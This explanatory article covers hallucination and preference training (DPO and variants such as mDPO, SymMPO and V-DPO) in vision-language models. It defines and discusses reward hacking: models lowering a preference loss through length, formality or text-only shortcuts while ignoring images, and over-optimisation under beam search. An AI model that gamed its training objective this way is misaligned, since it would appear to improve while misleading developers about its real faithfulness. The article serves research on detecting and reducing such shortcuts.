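# Reward hacking and hallucination in preference optimisation for vision-language models

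## What are preference training, hallucination and reward hacking in a vision-language model?

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use such models to caption photographs, read documents and answer questions about pictures. The answers often include content that the image does not support, which researchers call hallucination. For example, a model may mention a fork that is not in the picture or call a red car blue.

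Preference optimisation is a common remedy for hallucination. Developers collect preference pairs, which are two answers to the same question about an image, one marked as better (chosen) and the other as worse (rejected), and train the model to favour the chosen answers. Measured hallucination often falls afterwards. But a model can also score better on the training objective without becoming more faithful to the image, for instance by copying the length or tone of the chosen answers. Raising the score without making the improvement that the designers wanted is usually called reward hacking.

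### From image to answer

A vision-language model usually has three parts. A vision encoder cuts the image into patches and turns them into vectors. A connector converts those vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The language model processes the image and the question together and writes the answer.

The connector can be very simple. In LLaVA, the open model from *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), an encoder $g$ turns the image $X_v$ into features $Z_v = g(X_v)$, and a single trainable matrix $W$ maps these to visual tokens $H_v = W Z_v$. The visual tokens have the same dimension as word embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside a language model. In its Qwen3-VL models, Alibaba's Qwen team (2025) uses a small two-layer network that compresses each 2×2 block of image features into one visual token. The team also feeds features from three levels of the encoder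 into the first three layers of the language model, so that less visual detail is lost. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that in the earlier Qwen2.5-VL, the patch vectors go into the language model's context like the embedding of any other token.

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes training in three steps. Developers first train the encoder and the language model separately, on images and on text. They then use image-caption pairs to align the two, and finally tune the combined model on instructions about images. Qwen3-VL is trained in a similar order. Its first stage trains only the connector between the encoder and the language model, on about 67 billion tokens, and the next stage trains all three parts on about a trillion. The language model has therefore already learned which words tend to follow which before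 it receives any images.

Those habits matter because the model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Write $m$ for the image, $q$ for the question and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_N)$ for the answer. The probability of the whole answer is a product:

$$\pi(y \mid m, q) = \prod_{t=1}^{N} \pi(y_t \mid m, q, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is everything the model has written before position $t$. Each new token depends on the image and the text so far, though that text alone would often be enough to guess the token fairly well.

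### When language habits outweigh the image

*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) describes a captioning system that labelled a photograph as a plate of food with broccoli and a fork, although there was no fork. The researchers had also trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone. The image-only model predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, while the text-only model's top prediction for the last word was "fork". Across the captioning systems compared, those that hallucinated more also made errors that agreed more with the text-only model.

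Those captioning networks were small by today's standards, but the first models built on large language models showed the same pattern. Li and colleagues counted how often four such models invented each kind of object on MSCOCO, a set of everyday photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object. Roughly half of the invented objects were among the ten most frequent kinds in the dataset. In pictures with a dining table, more than half were among the ten kinds that most often appear alongside dining tables. If the models invented every kind equally often, ten kinds would account for only an eighth of the invented objects.

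A more direct test is to show a model something familiar with one detail changed. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures to give dogs a fifth leg and the Adidas logo a fourth stripe, then asked neutral questions such as how many legs the animal has. Five leading models of early 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, scored 100% on the unaltered pictures but averaged 17.05% counting accuracy on the altered ones. Of all answers, 75.70% matched the specific number that a model working from memory would give, whereas weak counting, a known problem, should spread the wrong answers across different numbers. Adding the brand or subject name to the altered picture lowered accuracy by a further 2 to 6 points. Blanking out the background raised accuracy by about 21 points, so the familiar setting helped trigger the memorised answer.

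A model may fail to use an image in its context partly because of attention, the mechanism by which each new token draws on earlier ones. The model compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from every earlier position and draws most on the best matches. *Look on Demand* (2026) points out that during an answer the queries come from text positions, and that pretraining has tuned them to match text, so they match the keys of visual tokens less well. When Qwen3-VL-8B produced the first token of its answer, it gave most of its attention to text and much less to the image.

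*FADE* (Guo, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes hallucination to some of the language model's feed-forward steps. Each layer of a language model has an attention step, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward step, which works on each position separately. The team measured how far each step pushed LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model from 2023 still used in much of this research, towards the right answer on 50 yes/no questions about objects. Attention pushed towards the right answer whether the model answered correctly (+1.2) or not (+0.8). The feed-forward steps in layers 16 to 22 pushed towards the right answer when the model answered correctly (+8.4) and away from it when it did not (−3.5). Guo and colleagues conclude that these steps bring in language habits that override the visual evidence.

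That is suggestive, but there were only ten wrong answers, and a push towards a wrong answer does not by itself prove that the push comes from language. The proposed remedy, damping the feed-forward output in that band of layers, also has a fairly small effect. It lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions with at least one wrong object from 49.8% to 46.6%.

*Contrast Where It Matters* (2026) finds, on the same model, that a different object in the image can also cause a hallucinated "yes". The model then uses the image but relies on the wrong part of it, as when a knife leads to the word "fork". *Finding the Correct Visual Evidence Without Forgetting* (2026) reports that models also tend to lose track of the relevant visual evidence over a long answer. Only some hallucinations, therefore, occur because the language model ignores the image, and a training method that fixes only those will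 leave the rest in place.

### Objects, attributes, relations and names

Suppose a photograph shows a red car parked beside a stone bridge. A caption can go wrong in four ways that will matter later.

- It can mention a cyclist who is not there. This is an object error.
- It can call the car blue, or say that there are two cars, or that the car is moving. These are attribute errors. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, a benchmark of annotated images, divide attributes into state (such as colour or shape), number and action.
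- It can put the car on the bridge. This is a relation error. AMBER tests only one relation, whether two objects touch.
- It can call the bridge the Ponte Vecchio when it is some other bridge. This is a name error.

An entity is anything an answer refers to, such as the bridge, and a named entity is a particular one with a proper name, such as a person, landmark or brand. Unless a sign in the picture shows the name, the name is not in the image. The model has to recognise the thing and then recall its name, so it can get the name wrong even when the encoder represents the stone bridge well.

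How well a model recalls an entity depends on how often that entity appeared in training. The Qwen team notes that real-world entities follow a long-tailed distribution, in which a few prominent ones appear often and with good annotations, while most are rare. For Qwen3-VL, the team sampled prominent entities more heavily and included rare ones in smaller proportions. This gives broad coverage, but the model still sees a minor landmark far less often than a famous one.

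### From preferences to the DPO loss

Most of the training in later sections is based on direct preference optimisation (DPO). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived it for text models in *Direct Preference Optimization*, and it needs almost no change to work with images. Let $x$ be the input, which includes both the image and the question, $y_w$ the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one.

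The derivation starts from a model of how people choose. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every answer has a hidden reward $r(x, y)$ and that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends on the difference between their rewards:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x, y_w)}}{e^{r(x, y_w)} + e^{r(x, y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. Adding the same amount to both rewards leaves the probability unchanged, a property the derivation will use.

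Next comes the goal of training. Before DPO, developers fitted a separate reward model to the preference pairs and then used reinforcement learning to find a model $\pi$ with high reward:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the model is penalised for moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only for answers like those it learned from. Without the penalty, the model being trained may also end up producing only a handful of high-scoring answers.

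This problem has an exact solution. Write the KL term out as an expectation, divide by $-\beta$, and the maximisation turns into

$$\min_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta} r(x, y)\right]$$

Now define a new distribution that takes the reference model's probabilities and reweights them by reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

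$Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The quantity to minimise then becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the first reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best model for that reward.

In practice nobody can use this formula directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. The trick in DPO is to run it backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

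$$r(x, y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term is the same for both answers in a pair, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference, so it drops out. What remains of the reward is something any developer can compute from two sets of probabilities. It is the implicit reward of the model in training, $\pi_\theta$:

$$\hat r_\theta(x, y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

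Call the difference $M = \hat r_\theta(x, y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x, y_l)$ the margin. The DPO loss is the negative log of the probability that Bradley-Terry assigns to the preference people actually expressed, averaged over the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(M)\big]$$

Training needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh samples from the model. *MDPO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) writes the same loss with the image as an explicit input, but this does not guarantee that the model uses the image.

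Before training, $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the same model, so both implicit rewards are zero, the margin $M$ is 0 and the loss is $-\log 0.5 = \ln 2$, about 0.69. If training raises the margin to 4, the loss falls to $\ln(1 + e^{-4})$, about 0.018. The last column of the table shows how strongly the pair still affects the model. Rafailov and colleagues show that the gradient raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(-M)$.

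| Margin $M$ | Probability that the chosen answer is better, $\sigma(M)$ | Loss | $\sigma(-M)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 4.018 | 0.982 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

Once the margin reaches 4, the pair has almost no further effect on the model. The loss depends only on the margin. It is 0.018 when the chosen answer is at +4 and the rejected one is at 0, and it is the same when they are at −2 and −6, even though both answers are then less likely than they were before training.

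### The implicit reward is a sum over tokens

The probability of an answer is a product over its tokens, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. The implicit reward therefore splits up exactly, as Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACPO*, write it for vision-language models:

$$\hat r_\theta(x, y) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{N} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

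For example, suppose the chosen answer is "A dog lies on the carpet", the rejected answer is "A dog lies on the sofa", and each word is one token. The first five words have the same context in both answers, so their terms are equal and cancel in the margin. The whole margin comes from "carpet" and "sofa". If both answers continued with the same second sentence, its words would not cancel, because they would follow different text.

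The sum also grows with length, as Huang and colleagues point out, so longer answers can reach a given margin with smaller changes per token. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value used in *MDPO*, a margin of 4 requires the log ratios of the two answers to differ by 40. In the dog example, the relative probability of two words would have to change by a factor of $e^{40}$. Two answers of 100 tokens each, different from the first word on, can reach the same margin if every token's probability shifts by a factor of about 1.2. Most of those tokens may have nothing to do with the error that made one answer worse. The label applies to the whole answer and doesn't specify which tokens' probabilities should change.

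Can DPO work it out anyway? Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, argue that to some extent it can. They treat each token as a separate decision with its own reward $r(s_t, a_t)$, where $s_t$ is the text so far and $a_t$ the next token. At the optimum,

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t, a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

$V^*(s)$ is the best outcome still achievable from a partial answer $s$, counting both future reward and the penalty for departing from the reference model. Each token's term in the sum therefore reflects its own reward plus the change it makes to $V^*$. When the terms are added up over an answer, all the $V^*$ values cancel except the first, which is the same for both answers in a pair. The token-level and whole-answer views therefore lead to the same loss.

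To see whether this happens in practice, the team trained a text model with 2.8 billion parameters on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and altered two facts, raising the salary from 38 thousand to 250 thousand and turning an entry-level job into a management position. The per-token implicit rewards changed mainly on the altered words. This is encouraging, but it is a qualitative result from a few examples without images. If DPO reliably identified erroneous words, there would be little reason to give them extra weight by hand, as a family of methods for vision-language models now does.

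### Two senses of reward hacking

In the strict sense, reward hacking requires an explicit reward, which may come from a learned reward model, another AI system acting as judge, or a program that checks answers. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses $r^*$ for what developers want and $\tilde r$ for the proxy used in training. Reward hacking occurs when optimisation moves probability towards answers that score high on $\tilde r$ while $r^*$ gets worse. The survey takes its formal definition from Skalse and colleagues, who require that optimising the proxy strictly lower the expected true reward. For example, a judge that scores captions might favour rich detail. The model then adds more detail and its score rises, but a growing share of that detail is invented.

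In the wider sense, reward hacking means lowering a preference loss without the improvement that the preference pairs were supposed to teach. This can happen in DPO even though it has no external score to exploit. Suppose the chosen answers in a dataset happen to be both more accurate and more formal than the rejected ones. A model that learns only the formality will widen its margins and lower its loss, but it will mention forks that aren't in the image as often as before. This counts as reward hacking even if the model gets no worse.

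One can reasonably object to stretching the term this far. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers and training reinforces those that score well, so training can find answers that the scorer wrongly rates highly. Standard DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs and does not search for high-scoring answers. Rafailov and colleagues state in *From r to Q* that DPO does not train a model to maximise reward. On this view, the formality example is ordinary shortcut learning, as when an image classifier recognises cows by the grass around them.

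The distinction is less clear than that, though, because the same paper shows that searching for the most probable answer under a DPO-trained model amounts to searching for high implicit reward. The team tried this with beam search, which keeps several candidate answers at once and extends the most probable. Five beams raised the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries by 10 to 15%. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, which the researchers took as a sign of over-optimisation. The survey also counts DPO among the methods whose optimisation pressure produces reward hacking.

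Authors use "reward hacking" in both senses, often without saying which. From here on, "strict sense" means the exploitation of an explicit reward, and "wider sense" means a preference loss that falls without the intended improvement. Evidence of reward hacking in the strict sense should include a score that rises while an independent measure of quality drops. In the wider sense, the loss looks normal, so only measuring hallucination separately can reveal the problem.

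### How researchers count hallucinations

The oldest measure still in wide use is CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018. It maps the objects mentioned in a caption onto the 80 MSCOCO object categories ("player" counts as "person"), then checks each one against the image's object labels and several human-written captions. CHAIRi is the share of object mentions that are wrong, and CHAIRs is the share of captions with at least one wrong object. Many papers also report object recall, or coverage, which is the share of objects in the image that the caption mentions. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) explains that recall is a check that reducing hallucination does not make captions omit image content.

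Suppose an image contains six labelled objects: a dining table, a chair, a bowl, a cup, a knife and some broccoli. A model writes, "A bowl of broccoli on a dining table, with a cup and a fork." One of the five objects it mentions, the fork, is not in the image, so CHAIRi is 1/5, or 20%. The caption covers four of the six labelled objects, so recall is 4/6, about 67%. For CHAIRs, it counts as one hallucinated caption, as it would with three invented objects. If the model had stopped after "broccoli", CHAIRi would be 0 and recall 33%, so a low CHAIR score means little without the recall.

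CHAIRi counts every mention of an object, including repeats. If the caption mentioned each of the four correct objects a second time, CHAIRi would drop to 1/9, about 11%, with the fork still there. Repeats are common. In *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, Lee (2026) found that 57 to 65% of object mentions in the captions of LLaVA-1.5-7B and four preference-trained versions of it repeated a kind of object already named in the same caption. CHAIR also depends heavily on the prompt, so two models' scores are comparable only if both got the same one. The original LLaVA's CHAIRs was 32.7% when Li and colleagues asked for "a short caption" and 62.7% when they asked for "a brief description", which produced captions about 40% longer.

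AMBER extends the idea to 1,004 images that Wang and colleagues annotated by hand, choosing pictures they expected models not to have trained on. The prompt is "Describe this image." For each answer, AMBER's own version of CHAIR is the share of mentioned objects that are absent from the image, and Cover is the share of annotated objects that the answer mentions. Hal is the share of answers with any hallucinated object. Annotators also listed, for each image, absent objects that a model would be likely to hallucinate, and Cog is the share of mentioned objects that are on this list. With the same objects annotated, the table caption would score 20% on CHAIR, 67% on Cover, and 20% on Cog if "fork" were on the list. AMBER and MSCOCO results are not interchangeable. Lee measured 14.39 on CHAIRi and 7.50 on AMBER's CHAIR for the same LLaVA-1.5-7B.

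A second part of AMBER asks yes/no questions about objects, their attributes and relations (contact between objects). Results from 2023 suggest that attributes and relations are harder than objects. LLaVA-1.5 reached an F1 score (a single figure that combines precision and recall) of 83.3 on objects, 64.6 on attributes and 65.6 on relations. GPT-4V, the strongest model in that comparison, also did best on objects, scoring 94.5, against 82.2 on attributes and 83.2 on relations.

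Li and colleagues proposed POPE because CHAIR is sensitive to prompts and length. POPE consists entirely of questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?" Half of them concern objects that are present. The absent objects are chosen in one of three ways: at random, from the most frequent objects in the dataset (popular), or from the objects that most often occur with those in the image (adversarial). The adversarial questions directly test the language habits that produced the fork. Early models did badly even on the random questions. The original LLaVA answered "yes" 95% of the time and was right on 54% of the questions, barely better than chance. Guo and colleagues reported an F1 for LLaVA-1.5-7B of 87.3 on the random questions and 84.2 on the adversarial ones.

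POPE is easy to run and score, but it tests whether a model agrees that an absent object is present when asked, not whether it would mention one unprompted. Its "recall" is the share of present objects to which the model says "yes", while recall in AMBER's yes/no part is the share of questions with the right answer "no" that the model gets right. Neither measures the object recall of a caption. None of the three benchmarks checks proper names. CHAIR covers 80 kinds of object, AMBER discards any noun outside its list of annotated objects, and POPE's questions use common nouns, so a model that names the wrong bridge in a caption can still get a perfect score on all three.

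## Can a model learn the preferences while ignoring the image?

The DPO loss depends only on the margin between two answers, so a model can lower it without using the image if the wording alone shows which answer people preferred. This is reward hacking in the broad sense, and researchers have tested for it.

### Training with the images removed

In 2024, Wang and colleagues tested whether removing the images from preference data would affect DPO. They trained two copies of Bunny-v1.0-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on the same 10,000 preference pairs from a dataset called Silkie. One copy was trained with ordinary DPO and the other with every image removed. They then evaluated both on MMHalBench, a set of questions about 96 images for which GPT-4 grades each answer from zero to six. The copy trained without images did about as well as the other, or slightly better.

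The team called the problem "unconditional preference", meaning that the model learns to prefer one kind of answer to another regardless of the image. In their examples, the DPO-trained model often accepted a false description in the question or made an educated guess without using the image.

This result comes from one small model, one dataset and one small benchmark. Ordinary DPO also achieved very little in this setting, so there was not much image-based improvement to lose. It raised Bunny's score from 2.11 to 2.28, and on Object HalBench, which applies CHAIR to 300 image descriptions, the share of descriptions with a wrong object rose from 43.0% to 44.3%. The experiment shows that the images contributed nothing measurable here, but it doesn't show that DPO never uses them.

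A measurement on LLaVA-1.5-7B suggests that a model trained with DPO learns a sizeable preference from text alone, though the image adds to it. In *V-DPO*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2024) measured the gap between the log-probabilities of paired accurate and hallucinated answers before and after training, once with the image and once with zeros in its place. DPO widened the gap by 18.54 with the image and by 7.58 without it.

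### Why the text often reveals the preferred answer

In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) measured how much the text reveals. They trained separate reward models, built on the open model InternVL2-8B, to pick the chosen answer in three widely used preference datasets. Some of the models never received an image.

| Dataset | Accuracy with images (%) | No images in training or testing (%) | Images in training only (%) | Pairs where the chosen answer is longer (%) |
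|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 85.4 | 82.5 | 59.8 |
| POVID | 100.0 | 99.5 | 98.8 | 31.5 |
| RLHF-V | 87.0 | 85.5 | 84.3 | 67.8 |

Removing the images lowers accuracy by less than two points. Length explains some of this, since always picking the longer answer would be right on 68% of RLHF-V pairs, and always picking the shorter one would be right on about as many in POVID. But when the team balanced the test sets by length, accuracy without images dropped only slightly. Subtler cues remained, such as irrelevant description in POVID's rejected answers. These answers were made by inserting hallucinations into standard answers, and the insertions often add description that the question did not ask for. A reward model can learn that irrelevant description marks the worse answer, whether or not the description is true.

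A model may score well without images and still use them when it has them, because the same mistake may be both implausible as text and wrong about the picture. The fourth column gives stronger evidence that models ignore images, since reward models that had images throughout training lost only 2.8 points on average when tested without them.

The shortcuts also failed to transfer to other datasets. Reward models trained with images averaged 91.4% accuracy on their own dataset and 68.1% on the other two. On those two, accuracy averaged 39.5 points lower on pairs that a text-only model got wrong than on pairs it got right. Giving more weight in training to pairs that a text-only model got wrong raised the 68.1% average to 78.5%. Although these were explicit reward models, they learned from the same Bradley-Terry comparison as DPO, so DPO is open to the same shortcuts.

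### Keeping the answer and changing the image

If the problem is that two answers differ in wording, one solution is to compare an answer with itself. In the method mDPO, Wang and colleagues add a loss in which only the image changes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m_w, q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid m_w, q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m_l, q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid m_l, q)}\right)$$

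Here $m_w$ is the original image and $m_l$ is a damaged version. The loss falls when training makes the chosen answer more likely given the original image, relative to the damaged one. Any change that depends only on the text appears in both terms and cancels. The full mDPO loss combines this loss with the ordinary DPO loss and an anchor that discourages lowering the chosen answer's probability.

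The team makes the damaged image by "randomly cropping less than 20% of the original image". This could mean that they keep less than 20% of the image or that they remove less than 20%. The first reading fits better with their remark that the result contains too little visual information.

| Model and training | MMHalBench score (0–6) | Object HalBench CHAIRs (%) | AMBER CHAIR (%) | AMBER Cover (%) |
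|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-3B, no preference training | 2.11 | 43.0 | 9.8 | 75.6 |
| Bunny-3B, DPO | 2.28 | 44.3 | 7.9 | 74.1 |
| Bunny-3B, mDPO | 2.96 | 27.0 | 4.9 | 67.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, no preference training | 2.19 | 54.7 | 7.4 | 51.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, DPO | 2.14 | 49.0 | 6.5 | 55.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, mDPO | 2.39 | 35.7 | 4.4 | 52.4 |

Most of the improvement came from the image loss. Bunny's CHAIRs rose from 27.0% to 40.3% without the image loss, and to 34.3% without the anchor. mDPO also improved with more preference pairs, whereas DPO did not. On MMHalBench, human experts rated mDPO's answer at least as good as DPO's in 89% of cases.

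About half of mDPO's gain over DPO on MMHalBench, when both were used to train Bunny, came from one of the benchmark's eight question types, questions with a false premise about the image. The score on those questions was 1.50 with DPO and 4.17 with mDPO. This would be expected if the model had begun to check the question against the image, though each type has only about a dozen questions. The score on questions about attributes fell from 3.92 before any preference training to 3.25 with DPO and 3.08 with mDPO. With mDPO, Bunny also mentioned fewer of the objects in AMBER's images, so some of the reduction in hallucination may be due to caution.

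### Two images bring two normalising terms

In DPO, the term $\beta \log Z$ cancels because both answers in a pair have the same input. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, point out that the mDPO image loss compares two different inputs. Each image brings its own normalising term:

$$Z(m, q) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid m, q)\, e^{r(m, q, y)/\beta}$$

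Subtracting the reward with the damaged image from the reward with the original gives

$$r(m_w, q, y_w) - r(m_l, q, y_w) = u + c, \qquad c = \beta \log \frac{Z(m_w, q)}{Z(m_l, q)}$$

where $u$ is the expression inside the mDPO image loss. Bradley-Terry therefore implies a loss of $-\log \sigma(u + c)$, and mDPO uses $-\log \sigma(u)$. It sets $c$ to zero for every pair of images.

What does the missing $c$ change? Liu and colleagues treat it as a constant during training and work out the gradients:

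$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta}\big[-\log \sigma(u + c)\big] = -\sigma(-(u + c))\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial \theta}, \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial \theta}\big[-\log \sigma(u)\big] = -\sigma(-u)\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial \theta}$$

For a given pair of images, both gradients point the same way and differ only in weight. At the start of training, $u = 0$ and mDPO gives each pair a weight of 0.5. The weight should be 0.12 if $c = 2$ and 0.88 if $c = −2$. The researchers therefore think mDPO trains too hard on some pairs and too little on others.

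The objection is correct about the derivation, but the mDPO loss is still meaningful. Preferences between answers never determine the part of the reward that depends only on the input, so one may choose it freely. For the implicit reward $\hat r_\theta$, which leaves out $\beta \log Z$, the sum in $Z$ is $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid m, q) = 1$ for every image. Then $c = 0$, and the mDPO loss is exactly the Bradley-Terry loss. This also assumes that preferences between images follow this particular version of the reward, which ordinary preference data cannot confirm.

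#### SymMPO gives each image its own answer

The remedy of Liu and colleagues, SymMPO, goes back to comparing answers under a single image. They pair each image $m$ with a similar one, $m'$, and obtain a good answer for each, $y$ and $y'$. Each answer is the chosen one for its own image and the rejected one for the other:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(m, q, y) - \hat r_\theta(m, q, y')\big) - \log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(m', q, y') - \hat r_\theta(m', q, y)\big)$$

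Each comparison keeps the image fixed, so the normalising terms cancel. The symmetry also prevents a model from reducing the loss while ignoring the image. Suppose training changes the two answers' probabilities in a way that does not depend on the image. If the first margin is $\delta$, the second is $-\delta$, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(\delta) - \log \sigma(-\delta)$. The loss is smallest at $\delta = 0$, where it equals $2 \ln 2$, its value before training.

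The team found the similar images with CLIP, a model that represents images and texts in a shared space, and collected 21,400 examples. A larger vision-language model captioned each image, and a text model used the caption to separate true claims from false ones and to write the answers. SymMPO also keeps the ordinary DPO loss and an anchor, and adds a small penalty when the two margins differ in size.

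On LLaVA-1.5-7B, with the same training data for all three methods, SymMPO had a hallucination rate of 42.7% on MMHalBench, against 49.0% for DPO and 50.0% for mDPO. Accuracy on AMBER's yes/no questions was 82.6% for SymMPO, 80.6% for mDPO and 71.3% for DPO. Without the symmetric loss, SymMPO's AMBER accuracy was still 81.7%, so its other components account for most of its gain over DPO there. The symmetric loss mattered more on MMHalBench, where removing it raised the hallucination rate to 50.0%.

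The results were different for descriptions. On Object HalBench, 12.9% of responses contained a hallucination after DPO, compared with 19.9% for mDPO and 19.5% for SymMPO. The researchers suspect the cause is noise in the machine-written captions, which tend to miss fine detail. But plain DPO learned from the same captions and did best, so noise alone doesn't fully explain the result.

#### Putting both images in one context

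Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, raise the same objection and solve it differently. Their method, in-context visual contrastive optimisation, gives the model both images at once, as $M = [m, m']$, and extends the question with an instruction to answer from the first or the second. With $\hat q$ for the question that points to $m$, the loss is

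$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(M, \hat q, y) - \hat r_\theta(M, \hat q, y')\big)$$

A matching term covers the question that refers to $m'$. The answers in each comparison share the same input, so $Z(M, \hat q)$ cancels. Because users normally supply one image, the method also trains on single images. When the model is right with two images but less confident with one, an additional loss pulls the single-image preference towards the two-image preference.

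Deng and colleagues also replaced the contrast images. Earlier synthetic ones came from a text-to-image generator, which redraws the whole scene. The researchers instead edited one detail of the original image and rewrote the answer to match, changing as little else as possible. The table gives average scores over five benchmarks for two 7-billion-parameter models, with each kind of contrast image.

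| Training | LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, synthetic | LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, edited | LLaVA-OneVision, synthetic | LLaVA-OneVision, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.14 | 59.14 | 62.46 | 62.46 |
| DPO | 60.32 | 60.40 | 64.97 | 66.08 |
| mDPO | 61.64 | 62.02 | 65.70 | 66.24 |
| SymMPO (without its ordinary DPO term) | 61.50 | 62.11 | 65.88 | 66.13 |
| In-context method | 62.83 | 63.35 | 66.26 | 66.82 |

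The in-context method was ahead throughout, by about half a point to just over one point. However, on LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave with edited images, its AMBER relation score was 70.47, below the untrained model's 74.51. This may be partly because only 828 of the 19,453 edits concerned relations.

Deng and colleagues consider the normalising term too hard to estimate directly, so they tested its effect by comparing DPO with the image loss used alone. The image loss scored 1.97 points lower with synthetic images and 0.56 lower with edited ones. This comparison doesn't isolate the term's effect, because the image loss both introduces the mismatch and stops comparing a right answer with a wrong one. The table gives better evidence, since mDPO has the mismatch and SymMPO does not, and their scores are within 0.2 points of each other in every column. The theoretical flaw is real, but it seems to have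 little effect on scores in these experiments.

### How V-DPO and CHiP use the image

V-DPO starts from the training goal instead of the loss. To the usual reward and KL penalty, Xie and colleagues add a term that favours answers whose distribution differs from what the model would say without the image:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(m, q, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid m, q) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid m, q)\big) + \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid m, q) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid q)\big)$$

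Following the DPO derivation from here, each answer's implicit reward becomes

$$\beta\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid m, q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid m, q)} - (1 - \gamma) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid m, q)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid q)}\right], \qquad \gamma = 1 - \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

The second logarithm measures how much the image raises the answer's probability. The method is meant to strengthen the image's influence, yet it subtracts this amount, which shrinks the margin on pairs where the image favours the chosen answer. A smaller margin gives a pair a larger training weight. The researchers block gradients through this second part, so it affects only the weight. Training therefore continues longer on pairs where the image helps to separate the two answers.

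They also built 5,000 synthetic pairs, some with two answers and some with two images. In one image pair, an editing model replaced the cake a couple is cutting with a pile of rocks. Training on these data lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR score on AMBER from 7.8% to 7.3% with DPO and to 6.6% with V-DPO. With human-corrected answers from RLHF-V, the scores were almost equal, at 5.7% for DPO and 5.6% for V-DPO.

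The log-probability measurements show a similar pattern. On pairs of answers, V-DPO reduced the shift that occurs without the image from 7.58 to 6.35, but the image-specific part barely changed (11.25 under DPO, 11.10 under V-DPO). On pairs of images, the shift grew from 9.37 to 11.01. So V-DPO's extra term helped mostly when the data already contrasted images.

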